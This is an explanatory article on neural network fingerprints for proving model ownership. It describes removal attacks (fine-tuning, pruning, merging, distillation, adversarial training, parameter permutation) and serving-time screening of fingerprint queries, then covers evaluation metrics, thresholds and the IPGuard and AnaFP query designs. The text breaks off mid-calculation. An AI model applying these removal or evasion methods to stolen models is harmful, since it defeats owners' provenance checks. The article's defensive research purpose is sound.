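# Defences that make neural network fingerprints resistant to removal attacks

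## What a model fingerprint is and how it can be removed

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the network does its task well. Training a good network takes data, expertise and a great deal of computing, but anyone who has its files can copy it. A model fingerprint is a set of behaviours or weight properties that an owner can use to show that someone else's network descends from their own.

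*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations in which owners want a fingerprint. In the first, a private model leaks through a careless employee or a break-in. In the second, someone slightly changes an openly released model and redistributes it in breach of its licence. Both have happened with well-known language models. But anyone who holds the weights can change them, and some changes weaken a fingerprint even when nobody intends them to.

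### The parties and the two steps

*REMOVALNET* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023), a study of how to strip fingerprints from image classifiers, distinguishes three roles. The owner trains the protected model. An attacker obtains that model and derives another from it, intending to pass the new one off as independent work. A verifier examines the suspect model and decides whether it descends from the protected one. In much of the literature, the owner is also the verifier.

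The work has two steps, which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge"), write as a pair of functions:

$$\text{Extract}(M_o) \rightarrow F_o, \qquad \text{Verify}(M_s, F_o) \rightarrow 0 \text{ or } 1$$

Extract takes the protected model $M_o$ and returns its fingerprint $F_o$. Verify takes the suspect model $M_s$ and the fingerprint $F_o$, and returns 1 if the suspect model has a sufficiently similar fingerprint. When the fingerprint consists of inputs to run on the suspect model, each input is called a fingerprint query, and the owner keeps the queries secret.

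Shao and colleagues count a model as derived from a protected model if it inherits a substantial portion of the protected model's learned weights, and with them its behaviour. A model that someone else trained for the same task, even on the same data and with the same design, is independent, and a sound test must not identify it as derived.

### A small image classifier

A small image classifier from *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) serves as a running example. It is a ResNet20, a standard network design for image recognition, and it classifies pictures from CIFAR-10. This public dataset contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, dog and ship. The network trains on 50,000 of the pictures and labels about 91 per cent of the other 10,000 correctly.

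For any picture $x$ the network computes ten raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, $Z_1(x)$ to $Z_{10}(x)$. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities,

$$g_i(x) = \frac{\exp(Z_i(x))}{\sum_{j} \exp(Z_j(x))},$$

and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. Suppose a picture scores 6.0 for cat, 5.8 for dog and less than 3 for everything else. The answer is "cat", with a logit margin of 0.2: the score of that class minus the highest score among the others. Where two classes tie for the top score, the margin is zero and the picture lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the answer changes from one class to another.

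It takes very little to push our doubtful cat across. An adversarial example is an input to which someone has added carefully computed noise, often too faint for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. If the person picks the wrong answer in advance, the example is a targeted one. The simplest recipe that Cao and colleagues review takes a single step:

$$x' = \text{clip}\big(x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(C, y^*; x))\big)$$

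Here $J$ measures how far the classifier $C$ is from outputting $y^*$, say "dog". The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases $J$. The recipe moves every pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the opposite direction, and "clip" keeps the result a valid image. Other recipes take many smaller steps.

Fingerprinting works because two networks can agree on almost every ordinary photograph and still have their boundaries in different places. Cao and colleagues trained 50 more ResNet20 networks on the same pictures, starting from different random weights. All of them scored 91 to 92 per cent, so accuracy did not distinguish them from the protected model, but the labels they gave to inputs close to the boundary did. The fingerprint in *IPGuard* is therefore a set of 100 such inputs with the labels that the protected model gives them. If a suspect model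 gives the same label to $m$ out of $n$ inputs, its matching rate is $m/n$, and a rate at or above a fixed threshold counts as a sign of copying. Cao and colleagues treat a match as grounds for collecting further evidence, which seems appropriate.

### What the verifier can see

This test needs only black-box access to the suspect model, meaning that the verifier sends inputs, usually through an online interface, and reads the outputs. The output may be only a label, as Cao and colleagues assume, or text. Some services also return probabilities or logits. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the verifier can send only a limited number of queries. With white-box access, the verifier can also inspect the model's weights and its internal activity while it processes an input.

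According to Shao and colleagues, white-box methods suit models that anyone can download, while black-box methods can also be used on commercial services, including a stolen copy that its holder runs behind a closed interface. The attacker normally has the weights and can study them for as long as they like, but lacks the owner's secret, which is either the particular queries or the random numbers that produced them.

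### How a copy can change, and at what price

Retraining from scratch, which means training a new model from random weights without the protected one, is the natural baseline for judging all alterations. Yao and colleagues grant that this evades verification completely. It should, because the result is an independent model, and a fingerprint match would lead to a false accusation. Removal is also worth no more to an attacker than the cost of retraining. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of 2.788 million GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised processor), or about $5.6 million, for training the large language model DeepSeek-V3, excluding earlier research and trial runs. A much smaller project, *EngGPT2* (2026), used roughly 250,000 GPU hours at a cost of about €500,000.

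"Retraining" has other meanings in this literature. When Cao and colleagues "retrain all layers", they start from the copied weights in every layer except the last, which they reinitialise. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, use the word for training a new network on labels from the protected model, which is a form of distillation.

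Fine-tuning continues training from the copied weights, on new data or for a new purpose. It can change every weight, or only those of the last layer if the holder freezes the rest. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an accuracy of 92 per cent after each of the four variants of fine-tuning that Cao and colleagues tested. For language models, fine-tuning takes far less compute than training from scratch. The later stages of training, which include fine-tuning, took 5,000 GPU hours for DeepSeek-V3, under 0.2 per cent of its total, and about 4,000 for *EngGPT2*. These figures probably understate the compute needed a little. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about nine days of such work on a model with 32 billion weights, because its developers ran each stage several times to find good settings. Someone who only wants to disturb a fingerprint can be less careful about the settings.

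Pruning deletes part of the network. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, typically the smallest. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as the filters that detect patterns in an image. Cao and colleagues pruned their CIFAR-10 classifier in steps, retraining it each time, and stopped when it had lost more than three percentage points of accuracy. They could remove 40 per cent of the weights, or seven sixteenths of the filters in the layers they pruned. Large language models tolerate even heavier pruning. *SparseGPT* (2023) removed at least half the weights of very large models in one pass, with no retraining and little loss of accuracy.

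*Small LLMs* (2026) found that pruned models outperformed randomly initialised models of the same kind when the budget for further training was limited. With unstructured pruning, the advantage persisted even when the randomly initialised model received all the training text used for both the pruned model and its parent. With structured pruning, the extra text could close the gap. An attacker who prunes a model therefore has a reason to keep its inherited weights, which some fingerprints rely on.

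Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits per weight, only sixteen codes are available, so nearly every weight changes slightly, but the network's overall structure stays the same. *GPTQ* (2022) quantised language models with 175 billion weights in a few hours on a single GPU, and models with one to three billion weights in minutes.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more networks, usually ones with the same design and a common ancestor. In the simplest version each merged weight is a weighted average,

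$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B,$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of the two models and $\lambda$ sets the proportions. If only model A carries a fingerprint, the average may dilute it. The arithmetic is almost free: in *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of small specialised models, a merge took seconds on an ordinary processor and needed neither training data nor training code. Finding a good merge took longer, since the study evaluated 156 merged models at about a minute each. Merging is also extremely common. According to *Model Merging* (2026), it produced roughly 30 per cent of the models on a leading public ranking of open language models, so an owner should expect to meet merged copies whose makers had no thought of hiding anything.

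Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student receives none of the teacher's weights and can have a different architecture. Whoever trains it needs only black-box access to the teacher, and pays for the queries and the training. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation can also be done without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three rival laboratories collected over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

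Distilled models also fit awkwardly into the definition of a derived model, because a student inherits behaviour but not weights. Read strictly, Shao and colleagues' definition excludes them, yet their benchmark includes them among the derivatives. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* explicitly defines unauthorised distillation as derivation. Lukas and colleagues distinguish "model modification" from "model extraction", which seems clearer, because a fingerprint in the weights cannot be expected to pass to a student that does not inherit them.

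Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool by computing adversarial examples against the current weights at each step and teaching the network to label them correctly. This reshapes the decision boundary around the training images, which can defeat fingerprint queries that are themselves adversarial examples. Lukas and colleagues found that a student trained this way escaped their test. The usual method runs a search of many steps for every training sample, as *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes. With ten search steps, an adversarial training step takes about as much compute as 27 forward passes (runs of the network on an input), 20 of them for the search, compared with about three for an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) gets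 the gradients for the noise from the same computation that updates the weights, so its method needs almost no more compute than ordinary training.

Anyone with access to the weights can also shuffle the units within a layer with little effort. The units have no natural order, so the model behaves the same as long as the connecting weights are shuffled to match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this parameter permutation among the common ways to hide where a model came from. It does not affect a black-box test, but a white-box test that compares weights position by position may fail altogether.

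### Removing a fingerprint and hiding it

A removal attack alters the copied model so that its fingerprint is no longer recognisable while the model stays useful. Yao and colleagues define success formally. Take a distance $d$ between the protected model $F_V$ and the attacker's model $F_S$, and average it over the secret fingerprint inputs $\mathcal{D}_{fp}$. The attacker wins if the average exceeds the verifier's threshold $\tau$:

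$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{fp}}\big[V(F_V, F_S, x, d)\big] > \tau$$

The attacker must do this without seeing $\mathcal{D}_{fp}$, using substitute data and far less computation than retraining would take. Usefulness also needs a threshold. Lukas and colleagues count a removal from a CIFAR-10 classifier as successful only if the altered model still labels at least 85.55 per cent of test images correctly.

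Serving-time evasion leaves the weights unchanged. A host who runs a copied language model for paying users can screen incoming questions for likely fingerprint queries, or alter the model's replies before sending them. Xu and colleagues call this "inference-time removal", but the name is slightly misleading because the fingerprint is still in the weights, where a verifier with white-box access could look for it. Ordinary settings can have a similar effect by accident. Shao and colleagues point to system prompts (standing instructions that the host places before each question), how randomly the model chooses words, and retrieved documents added to the question.

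People can damage a fingerprint without meaning to. They prune and quantise models to fit them on phones, and Xu and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a model to make it better at conversation can weaken a fingerprint that the person doing it has never heard of. The verifier sees the same altered weights whether or not the damage was deliberate. But intent matters when judging evidence of robustness, because a fingerprint that survives ordinary fine-tuning has survived only changes that weren't meant to remove it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, complain that most evaluations of language-model fingerprints stop at this kind of test. They ask for tests against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the fingerprinting method except the secret randomness behind the particular queries.

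Nasery and colleagues restrict even this attacker by assuming that the host cannot run a different model of equal quality. Lukas and colleagues allow their attacker unlimited computing power but limit the correctly labelled data, to at most 80 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels in their experiments. Both restrictions rest on the reasoning that an attacker with a good alternative would have no need to steal. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it becomes less safe as good open models multiply, since an attacker might then use one of them to help disguise another.

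### Intrinsic and embedded fingerprints

The boundary inputs in *IPGuard* are an intrinsic fingerprint: the owner finds the identifying property in the finished model and changes nothing. An embedded fingerprint is one that the owner puts there before release. Some methods write a coded message into the weights. More often the owner trains the model to give a particular, unlikely reply to a secret input. Xu and colleagues describe this as ordinary training on a dataset into which the owner has mixed a few secret pairs, each made up of a query $q$ and the reply $r$ that should follow it. The owner looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this total as small as possible:

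$$\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(q,r)\in S} \ell\big(f_\theta(q), r\big)$$

Here $T$ is the ordinary training data, $S$ is the set of secret pairs, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer is from the target.

Embedding lets the owner choose the signal, whereas an intrinsic method relies on whatever signal training left in the model. However, Cao and colleagues cite a case in which embedding only 20 inputs lowered an image classifier's accuracy by half a percentage point, and they note that even a one-point loss may be intolerable in medicine or finance. An owner also cannot embed a fingerprint in copies that are already in circulation.

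Researchers disagree about what to call embedded fingerprints. According to Xu and colleagues, "model fingerprinting" originally meant only methods that leave the model unchanged, and marks inserted by the owner were called watermarks. Papers on language models then began to call inserted behaviours fingerprints. Shao and colleagues keep the older usage and class all methods that insert a mark as watermarking. Nasery and colleagues call the inserted marks "invasive fingerprints", and Xu and colleagues also use "fingerprinting" for both kinds. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it can mislead readers who compare results across papers, because an intrinsic fingerprint is harmless to the model by construction, while the harm from an embedded one has to be measured. Here, "fingerprint" covers both kinds but not text watermarks, which are meant to trace a piece of writing to the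 model that generated it.

Designers want fingerprints to be robust, so that derived models still match after alteration, and unique, so that independent models do not. These goals conflict. Tang and colleagues argue that fingerprints built from weights can fail after extensive further training or structured pruning, while those built from a network's internal activity can show a strong resemblance between unrelated models. They propose tracking how that activity changes from layer to layer. Other designers rely on a few carefully placed test inputs, inputs that have already worked on simulated stolen copies, broad patterns of behaviour, or a reply that the owner has trained the model to give. They disagree about which trace of a model's origin will survive when someone else alters the model unseen, perhaps with the fingerprint in mind, but keeps it useful.

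## How resistance to removal is measured

To evaluate a claim that a fingerprint "survives pruning", a reader needs to know how heavily the model was pruned, how well it worked afterwards, how many fingerprint queries it still matched, and how many an unrelated model would have matched.

### Fidelity, effectiveness and efficiency

Yao and colleagues judge a removal attack on three measures. Fidelity is how well the altered model still does its task. For a classifier $F_S$ this is its accuracy on test pictures $x$ with correct labels $y$:

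$$\text{Fidelity}(F_S) = \Pr_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}_{test}}\big[\arg\max F_S(x) = y\big]$$

An attack's effectiveness is how reliably the altered model escapes recognition on the secret fingerprint inputs. Yao and colleagues measure its efficiency by the number of training iterations and the share of the training data it needs.

Removal attacks need to be judged on whether the fingerprint survives, how much accuracy the copy keeps and how much the attack costs, because an attacker can easily do well on any two by giving up the third. Retraining from scratch escapes every sound test, but at the full cost of a new model. Replacing every weight with a random number removes the fingerprint in seconds but leaves the model useless. Leaving the copy unchanged costs nothing and preserves its accuracy, but the fingerprint stays. Cao and colleagues expect the contest between owners and attackers to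 last until stealing a model and evading the test costs more than training one, so a defence need not be unbreakable.

Each measure has a counterpart for the defender:

| Measure | For the attacker | For the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The altered copy still does its task | The fingerprint does not harm the protected model |
| Effectiveness | The altered copy escapes recognition | The test still recognises altered copies |
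| Efficiency | Removal costs much less than retraining | Making and checking the fingerprint takes little computing and few queries |

Fingerprinting methods differ greatly in how much time and how many queries the defender needs. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of finding 100 fingerprint inputs for their CIFAR-10 classifier. The two sets identified copies about equally well, but one took 38 seconds to find and the other about five and a half hours. A host may also notice if the defender sends too many queries. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) report in *Queries, Representation & Detection* that one image fingerprint needs about 100 queries and another between 1,000 and 128,000. Most of the methods they tested gained little from queries beyond the first 50 to 100.

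A defence's effectiveness also can't be judged without counting how many independent models are wrongly flagged as copies, because a test that flagged every model would detect every stolen one.

### Counting matches

Many black-box tests start from the matching rate $m/n$ that *IPGuard* uses. For embedded fingerprints, the equivalent is the fingerprint success rate: the share of the $n$ secret pairs $(q_i, r_i)$ that the suspect model $M$ still reproduces. The attack success rate is whatever remains. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as

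$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[M(q_i) = r_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Its experiments embed ten pairs in each model, so a single pair moves the rate by ten percentage points.

The "attack success rate" is the percentage of verification queries that fail, not how often the attacker escapes detection. At a rate of 40 per cent, 60 per cent of the queries still succeed, so if the verifier needs only a quarter of them to succeed, the attacker does not escape.

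Tests on text also need a rule for what counts as a match. Nasery and colleagues describe several. The strictest requires the reply to begin with the expected words, a looser one accepts those words anywhere in the reply, and the loosest requires only a keyword. If the expected reply is "Paris", a model that answers "The capital of France is Paris" fails the strictest rule and passes the others. Looser rules make a fingerprint harder to remove but also make accidental matches more likely. Shao and colleagues define the general test with two thresholds, one for how closely a reply must resemble the expected one and another for the share of replies that must do so.

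Nasery and colleagues measure fidelity for language models as normalised utility, which is the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks after the attack divided by its average before. The benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, specialist knowledge and factual recall. They apply the attack to a model without a fingerprint, so that the score leaves out any harm done by fingerprinting. A large loss on one benchmark can change the average only slightly. Suppose a model scores 80, 70, 40 and 70 on the four benchmarks, and an attack lowers only the factual recall score, to 57. Normalised utility is still 0.95, although anyone who uses the model to look up facts would notice the loss.

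### Setting the threshold

The right threshold for a matching rate depends on how often independent models match, so it cannot be set from the protected model alone. Yao and colleagues therefore train several independent models that resemble the protected one, run the test on them, and use the highest similarity score as the threshold. For the boundary inputs of *IPGuard*, this gave thresholds of 0.250 on CIFAR-10 and 0.472 on a traffic-sign dataset. A suspect model that matched on 40 of 100 queries would therefore count as a copy on CIFAR-10 but as independent on the traffic signs, so an owner cannot reuse a threshold from another task.

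These reference models must be independent of the protected model. Lukas and colleagues define the set of derived models recursively, so that it includes copies of copies, and require reference models to be trained from labelled data without access to any model in that set. An owner who trains the reference models can guarantee this, but can be less sure of a public language model, whose training text may include the protected model's output.

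Some designers use altered copies as well. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, prepare nine derived and nine independent image classifiers and compute a separate threshold for each fingerprint, which in their method is a group of five related inputs. If the derived models have a mean matching rate $\mu_D$ with standard deviation $\sigma_D$, and the independent models have $\mu_I$ and $\sigma_I$, the threshold is

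$$\theta = \frac{\mu_D/\sigma_D + \mu_I/\sigma_I}{1/\sigma_D + 1/\sigma_I}.$$

If the derived models average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the independent ones average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.24, which is 2.8 standard deviations from either mean. The formula always places the threshold the same number of standard deviations from both means, so it gives no extra weight to avoiding false accusations. The verifier then calls the suspect a copy if enough of the separate fingerprints pass.

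Nobody can collect every model that might be tested in practice. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) acknowledges this. It defines its mathematical conditions over whole sets of derived and independent models, but in practice it replaces those sets with two finite pools. It also relaxes the conditions with quantiles, so that a few extreme models in a pool do not determine the result.

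### An example with 100 queries

Suppose an owner sends a suspect model 100 fingerprint queries and requires 25 matches, the threshold that Yao and colleagues found for CIFAR-10. Suppose also that an innocent model has a 10 per cent chance of matching each query, and that a match on one query makes a match on another no more likely. The number of matches, $X$, then follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and the chance of a false alarm is

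$$P(X \ge 25) = \sum_{k=25}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{100-k} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5},$$

or about 1.3 in 100,000.

Suppose two attackers have each altered a stolen copy. The first copy still matches 60 queries, so the test detects it even though the attack success rate is 40 per cent. The second matches only 15, so the test misses it. Lowering the threshold to 15 would catch the second copy too, but the test would then wrongly flag about 7 in every 100 models that are not copies.

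### When innocent models make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that all innocent models have the same chance of matching and that the queries are independent. Both assumptions can easily be wrong. If 95 innocent models in 100 match about 9 per cent of the queries and the other five match 30 per cent, perhaps because their makers used the same training pictures and network design as the owner, the average is still about 10 per cent. But each of those five has an 89 per cent chance of reaching 25 matches, so the overall false alarm rate is about 4.4 per cent, more than 3,000 times the calculated figure. Sending more queries would not help, because those five models would still match about 30 per cent of them.

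Overlapping queries also make an innocent model more likely to reach the threshold by chance. If the 100 queries fall into 20 groups of five near-duplicates, and a model matches either all of a group or none of it, an innocent model needs to match only five groups to reach the threshold. With a 10 per cent chance of matching each group, it does so 4.3 per cent of the time.

Real classifiers vary this much on some kinds of query. Cao and colleagues generated fingerprint queries with the one-step method for adversarial examples, and their 50 independently trained ResNet20 networks each matched between 6 and 66 per cent of them. If every network had been equally likely to match a query, nearly all would have scored within about 15 percentage points of the average. The same networks matched at most 9 per cent of *IPGuard*'s boundary inputs, so choosing queries well can greatly reduce the problem.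 Language models can also agree by chance. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) found that two models, one 4.5 times the size of the other, gave identical outputs on 37.5 per cent of its test inputs. A verifier using a 25 per cent threshold would have mistaken one for a copy of the other.

Godinot and colleagues propose a simple test that uses ordinary pictures the protected model mislabels and treats a repeated mistake as a sign of copying. This test can also raise false alarms, because a picture such as a blurred cat that looks like a dog will fool many unrelated networks. If mistakes were independent, a second network with 92 per cent accuracy on ten classes would repeat a given one less than 1 per cent of the time, since it would have to be wrong and also choose the same one of the nine wrong labels. But in one of the two collections of test models that Godinot and colleagues examined,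 derived and independent models overlapped considerably in how often they repeated the protected model's mistakes. The researchers note that fingerprinting generally has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, so the false alarm rate has to be measured.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) presents a method for recognising students distilled from a protected model. It computes a p-value, the probability that a student with no fingerprint would score so high by chance, and compares it with the share of such students that the test actually flags. In its most practical setting, the method recognised 55 per cent of fingerprinted students with no false alarms. Comparing the two rates is a sensible check, but with 100 trials, a test with a true false alarm rate of 3 per cent would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing no false alarms.

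A threshold taken from a handful of reference models is even weaker evidence. If the owner sets the threshold at the highest score among $k$ reference models, the chance that the next unrelated model from the same population scores higher is up to $1/(k+1)$. This risk is up to 10 per cent with nine reference models and up to 1 per cent with 99. To support a figure of 1.3 in 100,000 without the binomial assumptions, an owner would need about 76,000 reference models. Even 99 is unrealistic for large language models. Shao and colleagues' LeaFBench benchmark contains 149 model instances from only seven foundation models, and variants of one foundation model are hardly independent evidence about how unrelated models score.

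### Error rates across many models

Researchers often compare fingerprinting methods across a range of thresholds instead of choosing one. They score a set of derived and independent models, then lower the threshold from the highest score to the lowest. At each threshold, the true positive rate is the share of derived models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 1 means that every derived model outscores every independent one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

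A fingerprint test can have a high AUC and still be useless. If 5 per cent of independent models score above every derived model and the rest score below them all, the AUC is 0.95. But an owner who will accept false alarms for only 1 per cent of independent models must set the threshold above every derived model's score, so the test detects none of them.

Two other measures cover only the part of the curve where false accusations are rare. The partial AUC is the area under the curve over a limited range of false positive rates. Shao and colleagues use 0 to 5 per cent and rescale the area so that a perfect test scores 1. The true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives is the share of derived models that the test detects when it wrongly flags at most 1 in 100 independent models. This rate is zero in the example just given. Shao and colleagues found two black-box methods whose order reverses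 when they are ranked by partial AUC instead of full AUC.

These stricter measures need many independent models. Geng and colleagues test 120, an unusually large number, but a 1 per cent limit on false alarms allows only one among them. The result therefore depends on the second-highest score among the innocent models.

AUC also ignores the size of the gap between the two groups. Cao and colleagues object to this because an owner has to choose a threshold before seeing the suspect, and a wide gap leaves more room for error. They propose the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves:

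$$\text{ARUC} = \int_0^1 \min\{R(\tau), U(\tau)\}\, d\tau$$

For each threshold $\tau$, $R$ is the share of derived models that the test identifies as derived, and $U$ is the share of independent models that it identifies as independent. In their CIFAR-10 results, with queries from a many-step method for generating adversarial examples, the lowest matching rate of any derived model was 0.09 and the highest of any independent model was 0.03. With the boundary inputs of *IPGuard*, these rates were 0.71 and 0.09. Both methods have a perfect AUC, but ARUC reflects the wider gap, at 0.94 for *IPGuard* and 0.59 for the other method. Shao and colleagues also measure the gap, using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far apart the two groups lie relative to their spread.

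### How the choice of test changes the result

All of these numbers depend on which altered copies the evaluator makes. Godinot and colleagues tested *IPGuard* with 100 queries and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. It caught every copy that was unaltered, quantised or fine-tuned, and 94 per cent of the pruned ones. Among student models distilled from the protected model, it caught 64 per cent of those trained on the protected model's probabilities, 12 per cent of those trained on its labels, and 2 per cent of those trained with an adversarial variant of the label method. *IPGuard* would therefore look nearly perfect on a benchmark without distillation, but would average 26 per cent on one made up only of these three kinds of student.

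The independent models in a benchmark matter as much as the derived ones. Godinot and colleagues found that tests based on shared mistakes separate the two groups unusually cleanly on SACBench, a collection of models published with the fingerprinting method SAC, which is itself such a test. They suspect that the models in SACBench are not diverse enough and that the benchmark may overstate how well fingerprints work.

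The more accuracy an attacker is allowed to lose, the stronger the alterations a test can include. When Cao and colleagues pruned filters from their CIFAR-10 classifier, the matching rate on the boundary inputs stayed at 1.00 until they had removed three sixteenths of the filters in the affected layers. It then fell to 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and finally 0.71 at seven sixteenths, the most they could remove within their three-point limit on lost accuracy. With a one-point limit, the lowest rate would have been 0.99. The rate was falling faster at every step, so a five-point limit would probably have revealed a weaker fingerprint, though 0.71 is still far above a threshold of 0.25. The right limit depends on what the thief wants the model for, since a free phone app can probably tolerate a loss that would make a medical classifier worthless.

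*IPGuard* perfectly distinguished derived models from independent ones in its original CIFAR-10 experiments. When Geng and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with six alterations, including distillation and adversarial training, its AUC was 0.675. Against adversarial training alone, its AUC was 0.511, barely better than chance. The harsher alterations probably explain much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. Geng and colleagues protected a different network, a ResNet-18, and *IPGuard*'s AUC was 0.821 when they used MobileNet-V2 instead. They were also comparing *IPGuard* with their own method, which, unlike *IPGuard*, had chosen its fingerprints using reference copies made with three of the same six alterations.

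## Placing test inputs at a chosen distance from the decision boundary

Separately trained networks usually have different decision boundaries, whereas fine-tuning or pruning a copy tends to move the existing boundary only a little. There should therefore be inputs close to the protected model's boundary that altered copies still classify the same way but independent models classify differently.

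Cao and colleagues acknowledge that *IPGuard* depends on this assumption, which they support with experiments rather than a proof. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, every altered copy matched at least 99 per cent of the queries, while none of 50 independent networks with the same design matched more than 2 per cent. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, every altered copy matched at least 90 per cent, and none of ten public models with other designs matched more than 1 per cent.

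Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues visualised decision boundaries in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They found that changing a network's design visibly changed its boundary, but that repeated training runs of one design gave strongly similar boundaries, especially in wide networks. The CIFAR-100 model that Cao and colleagues protected was a wide network, yet independent networks of the same design hardly ever matched it. Both results can hold if the boundaries look alike overall but differ by small amounts in most places. In that case, a query can distinguish two such networks only if it lies very close to the boundary.

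### How IPGuard finds its queries

To make one query, the owner takes a picture that the protected model assigns to class $i$, picks another class $j$, and adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$\text{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x) - Z_j(x) + k\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(\max_{t \neq i,j} Z_t(x) - Z_i(x)\big).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The first term reaches zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second reaches zero once no third class scores higher than $i$. Suppose the starting picture is a cat, the owner picks "ship" as class $j$, and $k$ is 5. The model then scores the finished query at least 5 points higher for ship than for cat, with cat in second place. Cao and colleagues got their best results by starting from training pictures instead of random noise and picking the class the model considered least likely as $j$.

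The search is fast because it does not limit how much the picture changes, and most queries need only a few steps. Cao and colleagues also timed the Carlini–Wagner method, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and found it much slower. On CIFAR-100, *IPGuard*'s changes were about twice as large on average as those made by Carlini–Wagner.

The setting $k$ controls how far each query is from the boundary. If $k$ is small, a slight shift in the boundary can change a copy's answer, but if $k$ is large, the owner has to change the picture so much that independent networks start to give the same answer too. This is why some independent networks matched so many of the one-step adversarial examples, which lie far from the boundary. As Cao and colleagues raised $k$, matching rates rose at first mainly among altered copies and later mainly among independent networks.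 Their combined score, the ARUC, therefore rose and then fell, except on ImageNet, where it had not begun to fall at $k = 200$. They chose $k$ by trying different values, so an owner cannot tell from their work what value would suit another network.

### How AnaFP calculates the distance

*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* presents AnaFP, a method that replaces this trial and error with a calculation for each query. The owner begins with an anchor, a training picture $x_a$ that the protected model labels correctly with high confidence. In most of the experiments, the anchor's logit margin had to be at least 8. Such a picture is probably easy for independent models to classify too, and the method depends on their keeping its original label. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, anchors with margins below 2.5 yielded no valid fingerprints, while those with margins of 5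 or more yielded 57.

The owner then uses the Carlini–Wagner method to find $\delta$, the smallest perturbation that changes the protected model's answer. Its size $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The changed picture $q = x_a + \delta$ lies on the boundary, so almost any alteration could tip it back. To make it more durable, the owner stretches the perturbation by a factor $\tau$:

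$$x^* = x_a + \tau\delta$$

At $\tau = 1$ the query is on the boundary, and at $\tau = 1.5$ it is 1.5 times as far from the anchor. The protected model's label for $x^*$ becomes the expected answer.

The lower limit on $\tau$ ensures that altered copies still give this answer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any alteration changes any logit at $x^*$. An alteration could lower the new label's score by $\varepsilon$ and raise the original label's score by $\varepsilon$, so the new label needs a lead of more than $2\varepsilon$ in the protected model. That lead is zero on the boundary. Let $c$ be the length of the gradient of the logit margin at $q$, which is the fastest rate at which the lead can grow per unit of distance there. The shortest path to the boundary meets it at a right angle, which is also the direction of fastest growth. After the extra distance $(\tau - 1)\|\delta\|$, the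 lead is therefore about $c(\tau - 1)\|\delta\|$, and the requirement becomes

$$c(\tau-1)\|\delta\| > 2\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau > 1 + \frac{2\varepsilon}{c\|\delta\|}.$$

The upper limit ensures that independent models do not give the expected answer. Let $m$ be the smallest logit margin that any independent model has at the anchor. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which an independent model's logits change, per unit of distance, between the anchor and the query. Over the distance $\tau\|\delta\|$, each logit changes by at most $L\tau\|\delta\|$. The original label could lose that much while a rival gains as much, so the margin shrinks by at most twice that amount. The independent model keeps the original label as long as

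$$m > 2L\tau\|\delta\| \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \tau < \frac{m}{2L\|\delta\|}.$$

Suppose that $\|\delta\| = 0.5$, $c = 4$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $m = 3$ and $L = 1.5$. The limits are

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 0.3}{4 \times 0.5} = 1.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{3}{2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5} = 2.0,$$

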